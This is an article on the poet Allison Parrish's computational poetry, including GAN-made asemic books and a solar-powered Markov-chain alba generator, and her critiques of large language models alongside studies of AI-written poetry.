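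In her joint statement with Ryan in *Wendit Tnce Inf* (Parrish and Ryan, 2022), Parrish explains that she trained several GANs from scratch on images of printed English words. One learned from lowercase words, another from words followed by punctuation, another from words with an initial capital, and another from words in a second typeface. To make a poem, her program generates images of words with these GANs and arranges them in lines like ordinary prose.

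The result is asemic because a GAN of this kind works only with pixels. It has no list of letters to choose from, and its training doesn't label one shape as a "d" and another as an "l". It can learn the thickness, height and spacing of the strokes, which is enough to make a page look like English from a distance. Reboot describes the words as blurred, as if from sloppy printing.

Training on text would have been the more obvious choice. According to the publisher's note, reproduced by Edcat, a catalog of artists' books, GANs working with words or characters can write poetry indistinguishable from a person's. GANs were never that good at text, but language models were getting close by 2022, and the same reasoning applies to them. Parrish had no interest in imitating human poems. She wanted forms that "afford 'reading,' while remaining unreadable", so that people would notice print conventions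 they normally overlook, such as the capital at the start of a sentence or the space between words.

The titles of both works come from optical character recognition software, which converts pictures of text into characters. Parrish's title pages contain no letters, but the software has to output some, and for the second book it produced "Wendit Tnce Inf".

Ryan printed the 28 pages by letterpress and sewed the copies by hand. There are 56 copies, one for each possible result of rolling three identical dice, and each has its roll stamped in the back instead of a number.

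## The solar-powered poem generator and the criticism of large language models

On 15 July 2026 Parrish gave a talk about the Solar Powered Alba Generator, a handheld device that writes poems in sunlight. An alba is a poem in which lovers lament the dawn because it means they have to part. The device has a small solar panel and a Raspberry Pi RP2040, a cheap microcontroller (a simple computer on one chip) with 264 kilobytes of working memory.

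The poem generator has no rechargeable battery. In the abstract of the talk, Parrish explains that the chip runs only while the solar panel supplies enough power. Each time it starts, it trains a Markov chain on a collection of old albas and generates new lines. An earlier prototype had two supercapacitors, which hold a small charge for a short time.

Parrish compiled the corpus herself from albas, aubades and tagelieds (the French and German names for dawn songs) that are in the public domain in the United States. Many had never existed as plain text. At the talk she also presented an annotated version of the English-language corpus.

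### Training a model by counting

A chip this small can train a Markov chain because the training is only counting. Suppose the corpus is three made-up lines: "the night is gone", "the lark is awake" and "my love the night is short". The program records what follows each word.

| Current position | What comes next, with counts |
|---|---|
| Start of line | the 2, my 1 |
| the | night 2, lark 1 |
| my | love 1 |
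| love | the 1 |
| night | is 2 |
| lark | is 1 |
| is | gone 1, awake 1, short 1 |
| gone, awake or short | end of line |

To write a line, the program draws the first word at random from the top row, in proportion to the counts, and draws each later word the same way from the row of the word before it. It starts with "the" two times in three, follows "the" with "lark" one time in three, always follows "lark" with "is", and ends with "gone" one time in three. The probability of "the lark is gone", which is not in the corpus, is the product of these, 2/27, or about 7 percent. The program can write twelve different lines, nine of them new, and it writes a new one about 70 percent of the time.

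Many Markov chains use more than one preceding word. If this one used two, it could follow "lark is" only with "awake", and the twelve possible lines would shrink to five, two of them new. Longer contexts make the grammar smoother but keep the output closer to its sources. A large language model (LLM) also predicts the next word from the words before it, but instead of the table it uses a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. The network can handle long contexts that never occurred in its corpus, but training it takes enormous amounts of text and electricity.

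### "Five albas"

Parrish published some results from the earlier prototype, with an introduction, in Rhizome's *Five albas*. Since the beginning of spring, she had been putting the device in a window to catch the afternoon sun, and it had generated several hundred lines. The five poems total 42 lines. She smoothed the transitions, rewrote phrases in more contemporary language and changed pronouns to suit her views on equality in relationships. She hopes that the generated lines will eventually need little editing. The raw output does not appear beside the poems, so readers cannot measure how much she changed, but her edits were clearly more than light corrections.

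The poems retain some traces of the method. In the fourth poem, the phrase "When flocks, and herds, and concerns fail" appears twice, followed first by "this is it" and then by "Let me embrace you". A Markov chain does this when it reaches the same words again and draws a different continuation. The same poem includes "You will catch cold, and curse me", which Troilus says to Cressida at daybreak in Shakespeare's play. Another phrase from that speech, "the grasps of love", appears in the fifth poem.

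Parrish calls this relation between texts transtextuality, a term from the critic Gérard Genette. In this view, all texts are related to other texts, and she wants her poems to show it. She also wants them to show their materiality, meaning that a text cannot be separated from how it was produced. The solar-powered device writes no albas on overcast days, and it can only write them in the daylight that the lovers in the poems dread.

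She argues that LLMs erase both qualities, because the companies selling them present the output as if it came from nothing. The output still contains other texts, but users aren't told where the words came from. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, examined fifty poems that ChatGPT had produced in the style of famous poets. One was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing. Another began with a line of Byron's, and a third with a whole stanza of Emily Dickinson's.

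In February 2024 Parrish gave a talk to NYU's Digital Theory Lab that starts from the idea that LLM output is a kind of collage. That summer she began her class at the School for Poetic Computation with what was probably the same talk, titled "Language Models Can Only Write Ransom Notes". The school gives its thesis as "all automated text composition is a form of collage", which must include her own books. The annotated alba corpus at least lets readers look for the pieces of the collage, which they could hardly do with *Articulations*. The opening of the February talk appears in *I would prefer for my poems to not also be threats* (2025).

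### "Language models can only write poetry"

Parrish had made a more general argument in a 2021 essay, "Language models can only write poetry". It relies on the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between saying words and doing something by saying them. The Last Analogue's *Doing Things With Words* illustrates this with the sentence "the bull is about to charge". In Austin's terms, uttering the sentence with its ordinary meaning is a locutionary act. Warning someone with it, or merely describing the scene, is an illocutionary act. If the words frighten the listener, that is a perlocutionary effect.

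A language model puts words in a probable order, but in Parrish's view the output has no illocutionary force, because there is nobody using the words to warn or promise. Austin had treated poetry as a special case for a similar reason, since a promise in a poem does not bind the poet. Parrish applies his exception to language models, reasoning that if their text cannot perform acts such as warning and promising, poetry is all they can write.

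A poem, however, is a deliberate arrangement of language, which requires a person. Leif Weatherby's book *Language Machines* makes the same distinction. Programmable Mutter's *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* quotes Weatherby as writing that a poem "unites poetry with an intention", so a model can write poetry "but only a person can write a poem".

Other skeptics tend to criticize the quality of the poems. In *Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses* (2024), Seth Perlow describes poets who concede that LLMs can write poems on demand but insist that the results lack the style, emotion or creativity of true poetry. That objection weakens as the output improves, but Parrish's does not depend on quality, because even a beautifully worded promise binds nobody if there is nobody behind it.

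Her argument applies to every language model, including the one on her solar-powered chip, whose lines become poems when she arranges them. By the same reasoning, someone who deliberately arranges ChatGPT's output also makes a poem. The essay therefore gives poets no reason to avoid LLMs, and Parrish needs other objections to argue that they should.

AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, are a harder case. In *The marionette theater of AI*, Underwood describes agents on social media that make plans, decide to remember people and keep notes. When an agent orders a train ticket, its words have an effect. One can argue that they get their force from the person who authorized the agent and has to pay. This explanation works for the ticket, but less well for an agent that chooses its own wording to carry out a plan nobody gave it in detail.

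Some agents have intentions, and could presumably arrange a poem on purpose, if an intention is just a plan that guides what one does, but not if it also requires a body or the ability to answer for a promise. Austin's distinction cannot settle what intention requires, so the argument needs a further premise. Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, offer some support. They reject the assumption that a language is a distinct and complete thing whose essential characteristics a model could capture, and think it a mistake to credit LLMs with human linguistic agency. Weatherby holds that language systems can have biases but never goals. Someone who thinks that planning is enough for intention will accept neither view, so the essay's argument against that person is incomplete.

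### Energy, consent and control

In the introduction to "Five albas" and her 2023 interview with McNeil, Parrish argues against using LLMs, objecting that training one costs millions of dollars and emits thousands upon thousands of tons of carbon. In the 2026 abstract she writes that computers can and must help to make language new without such an impact. The alba generator shows that this is possible for short lyrics that a poet then edits. It doesn't show the same for translation or programming, where a Markov chain would be useless. A defender of LLMs could also divide the expense and emissions of training among everyone who uses the model, which leaves very little for each poem, but Parrish objects to the total.

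She criticizes the training data more strongly. She told McNeil that ChatGPT takes the last twenty years of the internet and chews it up, and compared generating text this way to powering an engine with "the methane that comes from decomposing corpses in a graveyard". In "Five albas" she adds that companies used people's writing without consent and claim to owe them nothing. The poet and columnist Katha Pollitt makes the same complaint in *AI Is Incapable of Poetry* (2026), pointing out that Anthropic took some 500,000 books and articles without asking. She would have turned down $15,000 from the company for five pieces of her work. Pollitt attributes the $1.5 billion Anthropic is paying to a court ruling, but it was a settlement over pirated copies. Parrish avoids such lawsuits by using only public-domain texts, but she does not think this makes a project ethical and called it only "a good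 starting point".

Parrish also objects that unaccountable corporations control the models. This is less true of models that anyone can download and run, although a company still chose what went into them. She fears a "democratic disaster" if the models come to stand in for the public sphere, which is the closest she comes to predicting large-scale harm. She takes no position on catastrophic AI risk or on regulation in these essays, talks and posts. The argument for data-protection law in McNeil's article is McNeil's own.

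Parrish also told McNeil that LLMs are "inherently conservative" because "they encode the past, literally". The remark makes more sense as a claim about what LLMs do with the past than about encoding it, which any model with a corpus does. Parrish's own corpus is far older than ChatGPT's, and she had to change pronouns in the albas herself. LLMs favor likely continuations, so unless someone steers them, they tend toward the most familiar version of whatever the user wants.

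There is some evidence for that. Leaving out the copied Chaucer, Davis found that 47 of ChatGPT's 49 poems used the two most common English meters and 42 consisted of four-line stanzas. Even its imitations of Walt Whitman, who mostly wrote free verse, were all in rhymed stanzas. The literature review in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) cites a 2024 comparison that found AI poetry less diverse than human poetry in several respects, including meaning. These findings support the claim that the models are "conservative" better than the claim that they are "inherently" so, because the models tested are now years out of date and default habits are among the easier things for a developer to change.

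### Poets who use large language models

Parrish writes in "Five albas" that some artists and writers are using LLMs to make work she admires. She also sees reasonable arguments for the models' usefulness and promising ways to reduce their harms.

Sasha Stiles, a Kalmyk-American poet, came to the technology partly through Parrish. In Scientific American's *Poetry was humanity’s first language technology. AI is the next*, she names Parrish and Ross Goodwin among the people whose work she read early on. In 2019 she repeatedly gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the line "Are you ready for the future?", adjusting the settings, and chose 30 of the hundreds of results for a cycle of poems. Some of the output was beautiful and some was misogynistic or pornographic. She then trained GPT-2 further on a 200-page manuscript of her own poems. This work led to *A Living Poem*, an installation at the Museum of Modern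 Art in New York that generates verse, images and speech from an hour-long script.

Stiles considers poetry a technology. She says people invented meter and rhyme to store important information before they had alphabets, and she sees the same human impulse behind AI. She also counts Alison Knowles's "The House of Dust", a precursor to Parrish's work as well, among her earliest encounters with computer-generated text. She and Parrish differ mainly over what a poet may build on. Stiles owned the poems she added to GPT-2, but the model had learned English from web pages whose authors had not agreed to it.

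Lillian-Yvonne Bertram fine-tuned GPT-3 on the writings of Gwendolyn Brooks, the first Black poet to win a Pulitzer Prize. Reason's *'AI Bullshit' Makes Poets Mad* describes how Bertram and two graduate students scanned and typed books and interviews into a 225,000-word document. Bertram named the resulting model Warpland 2.0 and gave it and the ordinary GPT-3 the same prompt, "Tell me a Black story." The ordinary model wrote about a poor inner-city family who overcome their grief after the father dies in a drive-by shooting. Warpland 2.0 turned the prompt into a kind of chant, with requests to hear about "the Black enigma" and "the Black enchantment".

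The comparison, which required an LLM, illustrates Parrish's complaint about stereotypes and shows that a poet can push a model away from its defaults. When Bertram announced in July 2023 that the collection, *A Black Story May Contain Sensitive Content*, had won a chapbook contest, other writers were furious. The novelist Gabino Iglesias wrote of working hard "and then losing to an 'AI chapbook'". *Reason* replied that this may be the most laborious poetry chapbook ever made. That is a good answer to the charge of cheating, but it doesn't address consent, since Bertram apparently did not ask Brooks's estate for permission.

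### The AI poetry study

In November 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published "AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably" in *Scientific Reports*. They had ChatGPT-3.5 write short poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and kept the first five for each poet regardless of quality. According to Smithsonian Magazine, 1,634 people in the first experiment each read five poems by one poet and five imitations. They correctly identified whether a
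 poem was written by a person or by ChatGPT 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

In the second experiment, 696 people rated ten poems on fourteen qualities, such as beauty and rhythm. The researchers told some of them that a human had written the poems, told others that an AI had, and told a third group nothing. Overall, the AI poems got higher ratings. Porter and Machery suggested that non-experts liked them because they were easier to understand.

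Parrish responded in a social media thread under the name allison. She does not identify the paper, but her description fits this one. She objects to treating AI as a single technology that operates independently of human intention. She also rejects the idea that AI's purpose is to make things "indistinguishable" from human work, with poetry as a test of progress. She suggests a new title beginning "People who don't give a shit" and notes that the researchers recruited participants online and paid them less than a living wage.

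The complaint about the readers has some basis. Davis reports that 90.4 percent of them read poetry a few times a year or less, and Literary Hub quotes the researchers' admission that participants were partly answering at random. Davis also devised a simple rule based on stanza and rhyme that sorts about 88 percent of the poems correctly, so the poems were "indistinguishable" to these readers but not inherently so. However, participants with more experience of poetry did not do measurably better.

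Newer studies have used better-qualified readers, with mixed results. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared how 28 readers trained in creative writing programs and 516 other college-educated readers judged literary excerpts. When the AI worked only from prompts, the first group preferred the human writing by a factor of six to eight, while the second rated the AI's writing higher in quality. Training the AI on an author's books reversed the first group's preference. That makes the objection about consent more pressing, because the disputed books improved the AI's writing.

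Expertise has not helped readers much in telling AI poems from human ones. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) reports that 50 humanities students and graduates judged poems by established poets to be human 54 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for poems from a model that had been through a poetry workshop. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 judges with knowledge of English poetry recognized about 45 percent of AI poems and 42.5 percent of human ones. Both samples are small, but they cast doubt on the idea that indifferent readers explain the 2024 result. Parrish's other objection still applies, because she does not think it is worthwhile for a program to pass for a poet.

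In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalyzed the responses of the 230 people in Porter and Machery's second experiment who had rated the poems without being told who wrote them. For each extra point a reader gave a poem on a seven-point quality scale, the chance that the reader then called it human rose by 11.5 percentage points. This held for both ChatGPT's poems and those written by people. Readers may have taken their enjoyment as a sign of a human author, or they may have enjoyed a poem more because they already suspected a human wrote it. The data are not enough to tell which.

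In *On Artificial and Post-artificial Texts*, Bajohr (2024) considers the possibility that readers may one day stop asking who or what wrote a text. Readers in this experiment still connected a good poem with a person, even when no person had written it. But the researchers had asked them to name the source, so it is unclear whether they would have wondered about it on their own.
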